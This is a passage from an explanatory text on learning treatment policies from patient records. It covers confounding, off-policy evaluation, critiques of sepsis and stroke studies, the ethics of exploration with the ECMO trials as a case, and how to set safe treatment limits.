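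An average over all patients can hide harm to some of them. If 95% of patients gain 1 point under the new policy and the other 5% lose 4, the average gain is still 0.75. Researchers therefore need to report results for separate groups, but those results are also the least certain. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) developed its policy using data from 3,608 patients, of whom 342 were Black. A quarter of the 3,608 received vasopressin. At that rate, about 86 Black patients would have received it, at different times and in very different conditions.

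Kalimouttou and colleagues broke down their results by sex, race and age. But 45% of the patients were in one category, "other/unknown", which included Asian, Hispanic, Native American and Pacific Islander patients. If the policy was a poor fit for one of these groups, an average over the category would probably not reveal it.

### When the records mislead

More data make estimates steadier, but they do not remove *confounding*, a false treatment effect that arises because clinicians treat sicker patients differently. Suppose 200 knee patients have the same recorded state, but half of them have a swollen knee and nobody entered the swelling. Physiotherapists can see it, so they give 40 minutes to 80 of the 100 patients without swelling and to only 20 of the 100 with it. Suppose also that the exercise level makes no difference. Patients without swelling get a reward of 8 and patients with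 it get 3, whatever they do. The averages are then

40 minutes: (80 × 8 + 20 × 3) / 100 = 7

30 minutes: (20 × 8 + 80 × 3) / 100 = 4.

The software would estimate that 40 minutes is worth 3 points more than 30. Data from 200,000 patients would give the same estimate with a smaller margin of error. Recording the swelling and including it in the state would solve the problem, because 30 and 40 minutes would then have the same value within each group.

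In intensive care the error often goes the other way. Doctors give the strongest treatment to the sickest patients, who are more likely to die, so the treatment can look harmful. Conservative Q-learning doesn't correct the error in either direction, since both treatments may be common in the records.

### Estimating how a new policy would have performed

*Off-policy evaluation* means estimating from old records how a new policy would have performed. One approach is to look at patients who happened to get the treatment that the policy recommends. *Importance weighting* gives such records more weight if clinicians rarely chose that treatment. Sun and Tang use a standard version, in which the weight of patient i's record is

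w_i = [π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) / b(a₂|s₂)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) / b(a_T|s_T)].

The record covers T decisions. At each one, π is the probability that the new policy would choose the treatment the patient actually got, and b is the probability that clinicians would. If G_i is the patient's total reward, the estimated value of the policy is the weighted average

V = (w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + w_nG_n) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_n).

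Suppose clinicians chose level 4, which is 40 minutes a day, in 10% of weeks, independently from week to week. The new policy chooses level 4 every week for six weeks. Only one record in a million (0.1⁶) will match it. A matching record gets a weight of 10⁶, and every other record gets zero. A clinic with 100,000 records would have only about a 10% chance of finding a match, and if it found one, the estimated value of the policy would be that patient's result.

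Real clinicians often keep a patient on the same level for several weeks, so there would be more matches than this. But patients who stayed at 40 minutes for six weeks are probably those whose knees coped well with it, and the weights correct for that only if the state includes whatever the physiotherapists were responding to.

The *effective sample size* shows how many patients an estimate really depends on:

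ESS = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_n)² / (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_n²).

Four records with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4. If one record has a weight of 10 and the other three have a weight of 1, the effective sample size drops to 169/103, or about 1.6.

Policies close to current practice do much better on this measure. If the new policy chose level 4 in 20% of weeks instead of 10%, and the other levels a little less often, the average squared weight for one week would be 0.1 × 2² + 0.9 × (0.8/0.9)² = 1.11. Over six weeks this becomes 1.11⁶, or about 1.9, so the effective sample size is around 53% of the records. Old records are therefore reasonably good for evaluating a small change in treatment but very poor for evaluating a big one.

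Researchers can soften a policy to get more matches. Sun and Tang give 90% of the probability to the recommended treatment and spread the remaining 10% according to clinicians' habits. This keeps most weights from being zero, but the estimate then applies to the softened policy, which nobody plans to use. Researchers also have to estimate b, and small errors in it multiply from week to week. If clinicians really chose level 4 in 20% of weeks and the model estimates 10%, the weight of a record with six such weeks is 2⁶ = 64 times too high.

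*Fitted Q-evaluation* avoids these long products. It works backwards like Q-learning, but at each step it uses the action that the policy would choose instead of the best one. In the two-week example, a policy of always doing 40 minutes is worth 7 in the second week if pain is 4 or less, and 1 otherwise. Its total value is

7 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 1 = 9.8,

compared with 12.2 for the best policy. The calculation can use every week in which somebody in that state did 40 minutes, including the weeks of people who did something else before or afterwards. Confounding and thin support still affect it, though. The evaluation should also use different patients from those the software learned from, because otherwise the same three lucky patients would again make 50 minutes look like a good idea.

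Reading off the values that the software calculated during training is much worse than using fitted Q-evaluation. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, compared the two methods in about 450 training runs on stroke records and found that the values from training were 5 to 131 times as large.

### The AI Clinician and its critics

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and it can be fatal within days. Doctors treat it with fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and must keep adjusting both. In 2018 Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a system that learned a policy for these doses from intensive care records, with each patient's stay divided into four-hour steps.

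*Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* describes a forerunner that Komorowski and colleagues published in 2016. Their method sorted patients' conditions and treatments into a limited number of categories, estimated the value of what doctors did, and searched for a better policy by repeating the backward calculation. According to Rhee, the AI Clinician's estimated survival gains came from weighted importance sampling, in which one matching record can decide the result.

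In 2019, Gottesman and colleagues responded to this kind of work with *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, which aimed to make learning from patient records safer. Rhee counts seven pitfalls described in the paper, including unsuitable evaluation methods and too little analysis of confounding. Sun and Tang cite it for the principle that software should not recommend a treatment unless similar patients in the records received it.

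Later sepsis research ran into the problems they described. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) found that when one state contains patients in very different conditions, the learned policy tends to recommend no treatment. Confounding would produce this bias, because if the sicker patients in a state get the drug and die more often, withholding it looks like the better choice. The 2021 work reduced the problem by grouping patients on the measurements most closely related to treatment and outcome. It also sorted treatments into accepted, rejected and unobserved instead of recommending a single dose, so that a doctor could see where the records contained no evidence.

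A policy can score well and still give advice that contradicts basic medicine. In a conference abstract published by AMIA, a medical informatics association, Ren and Liao audited a sepsis model that lowered the vasopressor dose as lactate rose. High lactate is a sign that the patient is getting worse, and resuscitation guidelines recommend the opposite. One possible cause of such a pattern is that doctors sometimes stop active treatment for dying patients, and software trained on their records can't distinguish this from a deliberate choice of dose unless someone labels it. An evaluation based on the same records might miss such advice, though a doctor might catch it.

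### Vasopressin in septic shock

Kalimouttou and colleagues studied a narrower decision. Doctors usually treat septic shock first with norepinephrine, a vasopressor, and may then add a second one, vasopressin. The software decided each hour, for up to 120 hours, whether to start vasopressin. The researchers trained it on records of the 3,608 patients mentioned earlier, who came from five hospitals in California, and tested it on records of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

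In those records, clinicians had started vasopressin in 31% of patients. Under the learned rule, they would have started it in 87%, and at a lower median dose of norepinephrine (0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37). When clinicians acted as the rule recommended, the adjusted odds of death in hospital were lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). For a patient with a 40% risk of dying, that odds ratio would mean a risk of about 35%.

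That would be a large benefit, but the odds ratio describes an association in records and doesn't show that following the rule saves lives. Doctors who start vasopressin early may also give antibiotics early. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, point out that the data didn't include antibiotics, the results of bacterial cultures or whether doctors had controlled the source of infection.

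They also report an *E-value* of 1.46, which shows how strong a missing factor would have to be to explain the result. For a risk ratio RR above 1, the formula is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

When an outcome is common, as death was here, researchers approximate the risk ratio by the square root of the odds ratio. The odds ratio of 0.81 gives a risk ratio of about √0.81 = 0.90, or 1.11 when inverted, and 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) = 1.46. A missing factor linked to both vasopressin and survival by a ratio of 1.46 could account for the whole association, and early antibiotics could plausibly be linked to both that strongly.

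The reward is another weak point. Murray and colleagues report that it subtracted 20 points for death and added 1 for a fall in the norepinephrine dose. Without discounting, 20 hours of falling doses would offset a death. The rule's estimated advantage was 31 points (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). If the reward subtracts 20 points once for death and adds nothing extra for survival, preventing every death in the external groups, where 41% of patients died, would add only about 8 points. Most of the advantage must then come from blood pressure, lactate, drug doses and organ function scores rather than survival. This doesn't refute the odds ratio for death, which is a separate calculation.

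It also isn't clear that the rule needed machine learning. It recommends vasopressin for 87% of patients, which is not very different from giving it to everyone. Kalimouttou and colleagues compared it with simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when norepinephrine exceeds 0.7 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Murray and colleagues think these simple rules start vasopressin too late to be a fair test, and suggest a threshold of 0.25 instead, or starting six hours after shock begins.

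Natalie Achamallah, a critical care doctor interviewed in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, takes the study as support for starting vasopressin early, as guidelines already suggest, and not as evidence that software decides better than clinicians. But even support for starting early goes further than the records allow. Murray and colleagues cite earlier randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs that together give a relative risk of death of 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04), which could mean a small benefit or none, although most of these trials did not test timing. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes a randomised trial that tests timing by comparing thresholds of 0.1 and 0.4 micrograms per kilogram per minute.

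### A mistake about time

Hospital staff take measurements and change treatments at irregular times, and researchers often group these events into equal time steps before training. Of 13 sepsis studies that Sun and Tang listed, 11 used four-hour steps. After grouping, the state can include information that nobody had when the treatment decision was made.

Suppose a patient's blood pressure is very low at 8:30, a doctor starts a vasopressor at 9:00, and the pressure is normal from 10:00 until noon. If the software takes both the state and the action from the period between 8:00 and noon, the average blood pressure looks almost normal because it includes the effect of the drug. The software then learns that doctors give vasopressors to patients with nearly normal blood pressure. On a real ward, the readings from 10:00 onwards would not be available when the software had to choose a treatment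 at 9:00.

Tang and colleagues examine this timing error in *Off by a Beat*, published in npj Digital Medicine in 2026. Sun and Tang use the usual remedy, which is to take the state from one period and the action from the next.

The remedy can create a different error. Suppose a patient's blood sugar is normal all morning and jumps at 13:00, and a nurse raises the insulin at 13:10. The state now comes from the morning and the action from the afternoon, so the nurse appears to have given more insulin to someone with normal blood sugar. The high reading falls in the same period as the insulin, so the insulin appears to have caused it. Frost and colleagues studied intensive care patients on insulin and found this reversal in more than 70% of the cases where a blood sugar reading and the adjustment that followed it fell within the same period.

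Shorter steps reduce these errors but don't remove them. They also make importance weighting harder, because the weight has a factor for each decision, and an 80-hour stay contains 20 decisions with four-hour steps but 80 with one-hour steps. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same sepsis patients. Policies with one-hour and two-hour steps had the best and most stable results overall, but only with one of the two learning methods they tried, and these results also came from off-policy evaluation.

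### A simulated trial in diabetes

Frost and colleagues wanted to know whether such errors would show up before a policy reached patients. They used a simulator of type 1 diabetes with 30 virtual patients. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts this simulator as a substitute for animal studies of insulin systems. A trained program stood in for a competent clinician and adjusted insulin at irregular times. They then trained three algorithms, including conservative Q-learning, on the original records and on versions grouped into equal time steps.

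Because the patients were virtual, the researchers could test each policy by using it to treat them. When trained on the original records, conservative Q-learning and a similar method did considerably better than the simulated clinician. When trained on records with four-hour steps, all three algorithms did worse than the clinician, and up to 60% worse than they had with the original records.

Fitted Q-evaluation did not detect this failure. For policies trained on two-hour or four-hour steps, it predicted results 1.5 to 3 times as good as the clinician's, but the policies only matched the clinician or did worse. The evaluation used the same distorted records as the training, so it reproduced the error. With the original records, its predictions were fairly accurate.

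Filling in the gaps between decisions, instead of grouping the decisions, caused a different problem. Software trained on records with a decision every ten minutes learned to choose doses as if they could always be adjusted ten minutes later. When the next decision came much later, a dose meant for a short time could continue for too long.

The size of the loss may be different in practice, because a simulator is simpler than a ward and Frost and colleagues chose the times between decisions at random, whereas a real nurse checks a deteriorating patient sooner. But the experiment shows that a policy can pass a standard evaluation and still be worse than the care it would replace. Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the original times in the data and using methods that allow for irregular decisions.

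### A gain that disappeared in stroke care

Rhee's study shows how a gain can disappear even with one of the better evaluation methods. Rhee, who works at the Seoul company JLK, used records of 44,894 stroke patients from 20 Korean hospitals. The software chose among six combinations of drugs that prevent blood clots, with or without a statin, once in the acute phase and once at discharge.

Rhee based the reward mainly on disability after three months, rated from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death), and subtracted points if the patient got markedly worse within 72 hours. The learned policy scored 0.0101 higher than the doctors under fitted Q-evaluation (p = 0.0002). The E-value was about 18, which looks far more reassuring than the 1.46 in the vasopressin study.

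But disability after a stroke depends heavily on how severe the stroke was. Rhee built a model that predicted each patient's disability from information available before treatment, and changed the main part of the reward to

−(actual disability − predicted disability) / 6.

A patient who scores as expected now gets a reward of 0, whether that score is 4 or 1. Rhee made a similar correction for early deterioration. The policy's advantage fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.291), which is compatible with no advantage. With disability after one year as the outcome, the advantage fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

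Rhee concludes that the original reward led the software to credit treatment for good outcomes that were due to mild strokes. That may be right, but subtracting the same prediction from a patient's score under both policies should, in theory, leave the gap between the policies unchanged. The gap shrank, which suggests that the evaluation had not properly separated severity from treatment. The corrected reward also left out an extra penalty for death and a bonus for very good recovery, so severity may not explain the whole change. Rhee estimates that the correction could also remove up to 27% of a real treatment effect.

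Even the original gain of 0.0101 corresponds to only about 0.06 points on the disability scale, far below the one point that Rhee takes as the smallest difference that matters to patients. Doctors in these hospitals already followed guidelines closely, which left the software little to improve. The data also had poor support, because clinicians had used the most common treatment 35 times as often as the rarest. The effective sample size for importance weighting was roughly 94 of the 44,894 patients, or 0.21%.

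The high E-value did not rule out this problem because an E-value only concerns factors missing from the data. Severity was in the data, but the reward and the evaluation handled it poorly.

### Judging a claim that software beats clinicians

Rhee proposes a six-step checklist, which is based on this one registry and has not yet been tested elsewhere. The questions below draw on the checklist and on the other studies.

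1. What did the researchers compare the policy with? Luo (2025), in *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record*, recommends including simple rules and models that learn to predict treatment directly. One of the simple rules should be to give everyone the same treatment.
2. Did every measurement in the state exist before the decision? Ask for the actual times of a few measurements and treatments, and check whether the order survived the preparation of the data.
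3. How many patients in each state got the treatment that the policy recommends? The answer should include separate counts for the groups the clinic treats, such as people over 85.
4. What is the effective sample size? Rhee rejects importance weighting below 10% of the records. This is a rule of thumb, and 10% of a small dataset may still be far too few patients.
5. Do different evaluation methods agree, using patients that the software did not learn from? A claim that rests only on values from training deserves little trust.
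6. What did clinicians know that the software did not? Clinicians who made such decisions can list it. Researchers can also test an outcome that treatment shouldn't affect. Kalimouttou and colleagues used whether a death fell in an odd or an even time period. A policy that appears to change this has a problem with its data or its analysis.
7. Does the gain remain when the reward changes? The researchers should try a reward dominated by the outcome patients care about most, and correct for how ill patients were at the start. They should also give the gain in units a clinician can interpret, such as deaths prevented or points on a disability scale.
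8. Where does the policy disagree most with clinicians? Someone who treats such patients should read those cases one by one. A dose that falls as the patient gets worse is easy to spot in a single case and may be invisible in an average.
9. Has anyone tested the policy on new patients? If not, the most that the records can support is a reason to run such a test.

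## Why learning on patients has to be limited

Old records can show that a policy is worth testing, but finding out whether it works requires trying it on new patients. Software that explores runs small tests of this kind during ordinary treatment, on people who came to get better. Whether it should do this, and with which treatments, is partly an ethical question.

### The case for exploring

Patient records have gaps where clinicians rarely used a treatment. No analysis can fill these gaps, so someone has to try those treatments. This argument for exploration only shows that new data are necessary, and a separate trial with volunteers could also provide them.

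Clinicians already learn by trial and error, though. A physiotherapist rarely records the results in a form that other clinics can use, so her patients bear the risks and few others benefit. Software would record every attempt, so more patients could benefit. But this argument only supports trying treatments that a clinician might reasonably have tried on that patient.

Never exploring also has a drawback. Software that always chooses 30 minutes on the knee patient's third Monday collects no data on whether 40 is better. Suppose it tries 40 minutes with 50 more patients in her state. If the true average reward for 40 minutes is 5, compared with 6 for 30 minutes, those patients lose 50 points in total and the software can stop trying it. If the average is 8, they gain 100 points. With 500 such patients a year, moving everyone to 40 minutes then gains 1,000 points a year.

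### The case for limits

This calculation treats points as interchangeable, no matter who loses them or for how long. A sore knee may settle in a few days. But if a patient with a tired leg falls and breaks a hip, neither other patients' gains nor a better choice by the software next week can undo the injury.

Delayed harm makes a bad experiment hard to stop in time. Suppose software assigns 20 patients a week to an exercise level that damages the joint, and the damage takes six weeks to appear. By the time the first case appears, the software will have assigned 120 patients to that level.

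The patient who takes the risk may also gain nothing. If the knee patient tries 40 minutes in the third week, the result can guide her plan in the fourth, but if she tries it in the last week of her programme, only later patients can benefit.

A treatment policy that is better on average can still harm many patients. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) gives an example with four patients who can each have surgery or medication at two points. Surgery both times produces the highest total outcome, 30 points, but half the decisions leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Surgery followed by medication produces 29 points, and only a quarter of decisions do harm.

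In practice, nobody can observe the same week under both treatments. For outcomes that follow a bell curve, Li and colleagues estimate the share of patients who do worse as

harm rate = Φ((r′ − r) / σ), where σ² = s² + s′² − 2ρss′.

Here r and s are the average and standard deviation under the treatment that is better on average, and r′ and s′ are those under the alternative. Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value, and ρ is the correlation between a patient's two possible outcomes. If patients average 8 points with 40 minutes and 6 points with 30 minutes, both with a standard deviation of 6, the harm rate is 41% for ρ = 0, 23% for ρ = 0.9 and zero for ρ = 1. ρ cannot be estimated from the data, so Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values. Moving everyone to 40 minutes would raise the average by 2 points, but it might give two-fifths of patients a worse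 week.

A random choice also has no clinical reason behind it. A physiotherapist who moves the knee patient up to 40 minutes thinks this may be best for her and can explain why. If a random number generator picks 50 minutes, perhaps nobody thinks that may be best for her. Most doctors accept randomised trials, which also assign treatments by chance, so randomness alone doesn't make a choice unacceptable. Whether it is acceptable depends on which treatments could be picked.

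### What unlimited exploration costs

Suppose the software picks one of the five levels at random in 10% of weeks, each with the same probability, and level 5 (50 minutes) causes a flare-up of pain and swelling 30% of the time. For 1,000 patients over 12 weeks, the numbers are:

- 1,000 × 12 = 12,000 weeks of treatment
- 12,000 × 0.1 = 1,200 weeks of exploration
- 1,200 × 0.2 = 240 weeks at level 5
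- 240 × 0.3 = 72 flare-ups.

About 215 patients would do level 5 at least once. Some flare-ups would have happened anyway. If 5% of weeks at a lower level also end in a flare-up, exploring level 5 causes 60 extra ones.

The software learns very little from most of these flare-ups. If patients arrive one after another, the first 100 provide about 24 weeks at level 5, with 7 flare-ups. If the true weekly rate were only 10%, the chance of seeing 7 or more would be less than 1%. By then it is fairly clear that level 5 is risky for the average patient, but software that explores at a fixed rate keeps trying it on the other 900 patients and causes about 65 more flare-ups.

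Excluding level 5 from the start prevents the 60 extra flare-ups and gives each of the other four levels 300 weeks of exploration instead of 240. But the software then learns nothing about level 5, which may suit some people. Suppose a fifth of patients were very fit before surgery, and level 5 causes flare-ups in 5% of their weeks, compared with about 36% for everyone else. The overall rate is still 30%. If level 5 would give the fit patients 2 more points of function a week than level 4 over six weeks, 200 people would each miss out on 12 points because of the ban. The software can't detect that the ban is too strict for them, because it collects no data on level 5.

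Without the ban, about 48 of the 240 weeks at level 5 would involve fit patients, with two or three flare-ups. Two in 48 would suggest a true rate between about 1% and 14%, enough to show that these patients differ from the rest. The other 192 weeks would cause about 70 flare-ups. Nearly all the harm therefore comes from trying level 5 on people it doesn't suit, and a limit that depends on the patient's condition could prevent most of it without losing the evidence from fit patients.

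### Equipoise

Doctors who run randomised trials have long had to ask when they may assign a patient's treatment at random. The usual answer is when there is *equipoise*, which means real uncertainty about which treatment is better. *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (Freedman, 1987) distinguishes two versions of equipoise.

*Theoretical equipoise* requires the evidence for both treatments to balance exactly. A trial can hardly maintain that balance, because its first pair of patients contributes as much to the result as its last. *Clinical equipoise* requires only that the expert community has not reached a consensus. A doctor may prefer one treatment and still take part, as long as she accepts that competent colleagues prefer the other. Freedman adds that a successful trial should be likely to settle the disagreement. Clinical equipoise ends once no open-minded clinician who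 knew the results would still choose the treatment that did worse.

Learning software is almost never in theoretical equipoise, because it estimates a value for every treatment and the estimates are rarely equal. Clinical equipoise is a more useful standard. If some physiotherapists would give the knee patient 30 minutes on her third Monday and others 40, the software may choose between them at random, even if its estimates slightly favour 30. It shouldn't give her 50 minutes if none of the physiotherapists would.

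This is harder to apply to software than to a trial. A trial compares a few treatments in one defined group of patients, whereas the knee policy covers 550 states, and no profession has an opinion on each of them. Designers would have to ask clinicians about broader groups of patients, and ask again as results come in. They would also have to analyse and publish those results, because disagreements among physiotherapists can't be settled if the software only updates its own table.

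One objection to clinical equipoise is that it lets a doctor enrol a patient while believing that the other treatment would be better for her. *Rehabilitating equipoise* (2003) attributes the stricter view, that the doctor herself must be uncertain, to Charles Fried. Freedman replies that good medicine rests on evidence that convinces the profession, not on a doctor's hunch. This reply works well against a hunch but less well against an estimate from several thousand patients, which might convince the profession if the team shared it. Freedman himself thinks investigators must not choose to stay ignorant of interim results.

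Others would relax the requirement. Freedman quotes Meier, who thought most people would give up a modest expected gain to help research. Freedman doubts that enough patients would, especially among the very ill. Meier's view seems reasonable when the decision is whether to add ten minutes of exercise, but much less reasonable when the wrong treatment can kill the patient.

### The ECMO trial

In the early 1980s, doctors at the University of Michigan faced this problem with newborns whose lungs were failing. Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) pumps a baby's blood through a machine that adds oxygen, which gives the lungs time to recover. Of 40 dying babies above 2 kg who had previously received ECMO, 28 had survived. The doctors wanted a randomised trial but were reluctant to withhold ECMO from half the babies.

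*Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues, 1985) describes a solution called *randomised play-the-winner*. Each baby's treatment is chosen as if by drawing a ball from an urn that starts with one ball for each treatment. The ball goes back after each draw. If the baby survives, the urn gains a ball for the same treatment, and if the baby dies, it gains one for the other treatment.

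| Baby | Balls before the draw (ECMO : conventional) | Treatment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 : 1 | ECMO | Survived |
| 2 | 2 : 1 | Conventional | Died |
| 3 | 3 : 1 | ECMO | Survived |
| 4 | 4 : 1 | ECMO | Survived |
| 10 | 10 : 1 | ECMO | Survived |

Babies 5 to 9 also had ECMO and survived. The rule was to stop drawing once the urn had gained ten balls of one kind, which happened after the tenth baby. Two more babies then had ECMO. All 11 babies on ECMO left hospital alive, but three died later. One of the three, who died at 18 months, had suffered severe damage from a brain haemorrhage during treatment. The only baby on conventional treatment died.

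Bartlett and colleagues concluded that ECMO improves survival. Critics objected that the one baby treated without ECMO could not show how the others would have done without it. *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* (Ware, 1989) reports that this baby was the most severely ill in the trial, and that another hospital had reported that all 15 of its babies with a similar condition survived on a modified form of conventional ventilation. The conclusion therefore depended on old records, which suggested that at least 80% of such babies died without ECMO.

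The trial had only one control partly because of bad luck. From the third baby to the tenth, the chance of drawing ECMO every time was 3/4 × 4/5 × … × 10/11 = 3/11, or about 27%. Bartlett and colleagues wrote afterwards that they should have started with two or three pairs of balls, but that would have helped only a little. If every baby on ECMO survives and every other baby dies, starting with one pair gives an average of 2 controls among ten babies, and starting with three pairs gives about 3.

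Ware and his colleagues in Boston did not think these data justified routine use of ECMO, so they ran another trial. They randomly assigned babies in equal numbers to ECMO or conventional treatment until four babies in one group had died, then gave every later baby the other treatment. In the randomised phase, 6 of 10 babies survived on conventional treatment and 9 of 9 on ECMO. Of the next 20 babies, all on ECMO, 19 survived.

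When randomisation stopped, the difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). From the results for the 19 babies, Ware also calculated an 89% probability that ECMO was better and a 1% probability that it was worse. This calculation ignored earlier experience and started from an equal chance that ECMO was better, the same or worse. He thought further randomisation would be difficult to defend after these results.

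In a reply printed with Ware's article, the statistician Donald Berry argued that the earlier evidence was already sufficient and that assigning babies to conventional treatment had been unethical. Four of the ten babies assigned to it died. But the trial also showed how misleading the old records could be. In the hospitals' own records, 11 of 13 severely ill babies had died, and Ware's team planned for 20% survival without ECMO. If that had been the true rate, the chance of six or more of the ten surviving would have been less than 1%. The team had found the 13 babies by looking for groups with high mortality, which tends to exaggerate the risk. Berry's explanation was that the Michigan babies were generally sicker than those in Boston.

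These two trials did not end the dispute. The UK Collaborative ECMO Trial Group (1996), in *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation*, still called the value of ECMO controversial and ran a third. The Michigan trial's design protected the babies who took part, but it left so much doubt about conventional treatment that later trials had to assign more babies to that treatment. The design therefore did not meet Freedman's requirement that a trial should be likely to settle the disagreement.

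### Shifting the odds during a trial

Play-the-winner is an early form of *response-adaptive randomisation*, in which the odds of each treatment change as results come in, so that fewer patients get the worse treatment. The results have to arrive quickly enough to change the odds, which is one reason Bartlett and colleagues chose the method for babies who would recover or die within days.

Ware warns that the comparison becomes biased if the patients change over time. Suppose 30 and 40 minutes are equally good, and 100 knee patients split evenly between them have an average reward of 5. By chance, 40 minutes looks slightly better, so the software gives it to 80 of the next 100. Meanwhile the hospital improves its surgery, and the average rises to 9 for everyone. The overall averages are now

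30 minutes: (50 × 5 + 20 × 9) / 70 = 6.1

40 minutes: (50 × 5 + 80 × 9) / 130 = 7.5.

The software would wrongly attribute the benefit of better surgery to the 40-minute treatment. Comparing patients only within each period removes this error, but the estimates are less precise when the groups differ in size. If results vary equally under both treatments, 100 patients split 80 to 20 give about the same precision as 64 split evenly.

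Ware also objects to a long period of very unequal odds, in which an occasional patient is still assigned the treatment that looks worse. Some statisticians he describes go further. They think the odds should stay equal for as long as randomising is ethical at all, and that shifting them is too weak a response once the evidence favours one treatment. This is a good objection to 90:10 odds when the outcome is death, but it has less force when the choice is between two exercise levels that are both in use by physiotherapists.

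The number of future patients matters too. If a disease is so rare that most people who have it are in the trial, it makes sense to favour the treatment that looks better. With a common operation such as knee replacement, future patients far outnumber those in the trial, so a clear answer is worth more. Ware points out that an ordinary trial with ten babies in each group would have been enough to test his assumptions. He rejected it because eight or more of the ten babies on conventional treatment might have died.

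Trials can also separate the two tasks. I-SPY 2, a breast cancer trial, uses early results to guide the treatment of later patients, and promising drugs then go into a separate confirmatory trial. Learning software could likewise explore among accepted treatments and leave the final comparison to a trial that assigns them with fixed odds.

### Care, research and consent

Unusually, the ECMO teams asked parents for consent only after the draw had assigned their baby to ECMO. Bartlett and colleagues argued that only the new treatment required consent, and that asking earlier would confront distraught parents with confusing options. Ware's team had approval from two ethics boards, but he admitted that withholding information about the study from parents whose babies were not assigned to ECMO raised difficult questions. This approach would be much harder to justify with a knee patient, who has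 time to think.

Research ethics in the US has distinguished care from research since the 1970s. Care is meant to help the patient being treated, while research is meant to produce knowledge that applies to others, so research normally requires ethical review and informed consent. On this view, software that uses the knee patient's results only to adjust her own plan provides care. If the software also pools her results to improve the policy for others, there is a strong case for calling it research, because she would get the same help from software that learned only from earlier patients. The case is even stronger if the software changes her treatment in order to learn.

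Faden, Kass and colleagues (2013), in *An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System*, reject this sharp separation. They argue that ordinary care is far from safe, and that rules which burden research but not practice discourage people from finding out what works. A programme to prevent bloodstream infections in intensive care saved thousands of lives, yet concerns about research oversight almost stopped its expansion. They propose seven obligations, including a new one for patients to contribute to learning. In their view, some learning could go ahead without express consent, such as studying how often a hospital repeats simple laboratory tests.

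Their framework limits what software may do, because it also includes an obligation to provide each patient with the best care. Meeting it means comparing the expected benefit with what the patient would otherwise have had. Exploration often means choosing a treatment that looks worse for the patient at that moment. The loss may be small when the choice is between 30 and 40 minutes, but it is large for level 5. The number of minutes also affects her pain and her day, so it is a choice she would want to know about.

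The Hastings Center's *Ethical Oversight of Learning Health Care Systems* contains the framework and half a dozen critical commentaries. The bioethicists Howard Brody and Franklin Miller argued in 2013 that the line between care and research still protects patients from exploitation, because researchers and clinicians have different relationships with them. Commercial software carries this risk, because a company whose product improves with every patient has a reason to enrol people who don't need it, particularly those with unusual conditions.

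Pooling data can also be unfair to some patients. Hatherley and Sparrow (2023), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, point out that copies of the same software can come to behave differently as they learn in different hospitals. Training all copies on shared data prevents this, but the shared policy may then suit the majority and give some of the people who contributed data worse treatment than before. It is hard to ask patients to accept extra risk for an update that may harm people like them.

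For the knee software, it would be reasonable to get an ethics committee's approval and have the physiotherapist talk to each patient once before treatment starts. The physiotherapist would explain that the software sometimes chooses a level partly to learn, which levels it may choose, and that the patient can refuse and still get ordinary care. Limits are still needed when patients consent. Freedman argues that a doctor who offers a treatment she knows to be inferior is practising bad medicine even if the patient agrees to it. If physiotherapists agree that 50 minutes is wrong for a patient with a swollen knee, her consent doesn't make it an acceptable experiment.

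## Setting the safe range of treatment

The *safe range* is the set of actions the software may choose for a given patient at a given time. Clinicians and designers write the rules for it before the software is used with any patient. The software then applies these rules at every decision, so the range can shrink when a patient gets worse. Some methods also adjust the limits from data during treatment, but they still need written limits to start from.

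### Where limits come from

A drug's label is the obvious starting point for setting its safe range. The UK label for the antidepressant escitalopram sets a maximum of 20 mg a day, or 10 mg for people over 65, and rules out combining the drug with certain older antidepressants.

Exercise has no equivalent of a drug label, so designers must rely on guidelines and trial protocols. In *Clinical efficacy and cortical network modulation*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an arm-training robot in 38 stroke survivors. The therapists made an exercise harder only when the patient could do three sets of 12 repetitions with good movement quality.

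Treatment limits can be based on physiology when harm begins at a known threshold. Very low blood sugar impairs the brain whatever the cause, so an insulin pump can stop delivering insulin when glucose is about to fall too low.

Limits can also be based on which treatments are well represented in the data. In *Insulin4RL*, Frost and Harris (2026) prepared 376,310 insulin decisions from intensive care records for training software. They removed every change of more than 5.5 units an hour, partly to keep the software to safer adjustments. This is sensible when the records contain few large changes, but rare doses aren't necessarily dangerous. Software trained on the remaining records has no examples of the large changes that doctors may make in an emergency.

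Finally, the clinician can set limits for an individual patient. The knee patient's surgeon has seen her wound and knows how the operation went, and no guideline contains that information. When the sources of these limits disagree, the safe range should contain only the actions that all of them permit.

### Writing the rules down

Someone who has to write a set of limits could work through these steps:

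1. List every action the software can take, with its units. "Level 4" should say 40 minutes a day, seven days a week.
2. List what could go wrong, and ask the patient, the therapist and the engineer separately.
3. Write at least one limit for each serious harm, and record its source and who approved it.
4. Decide what happens when a measurement is missing or impossible.
5. Write the stop rules and the fallback plan.
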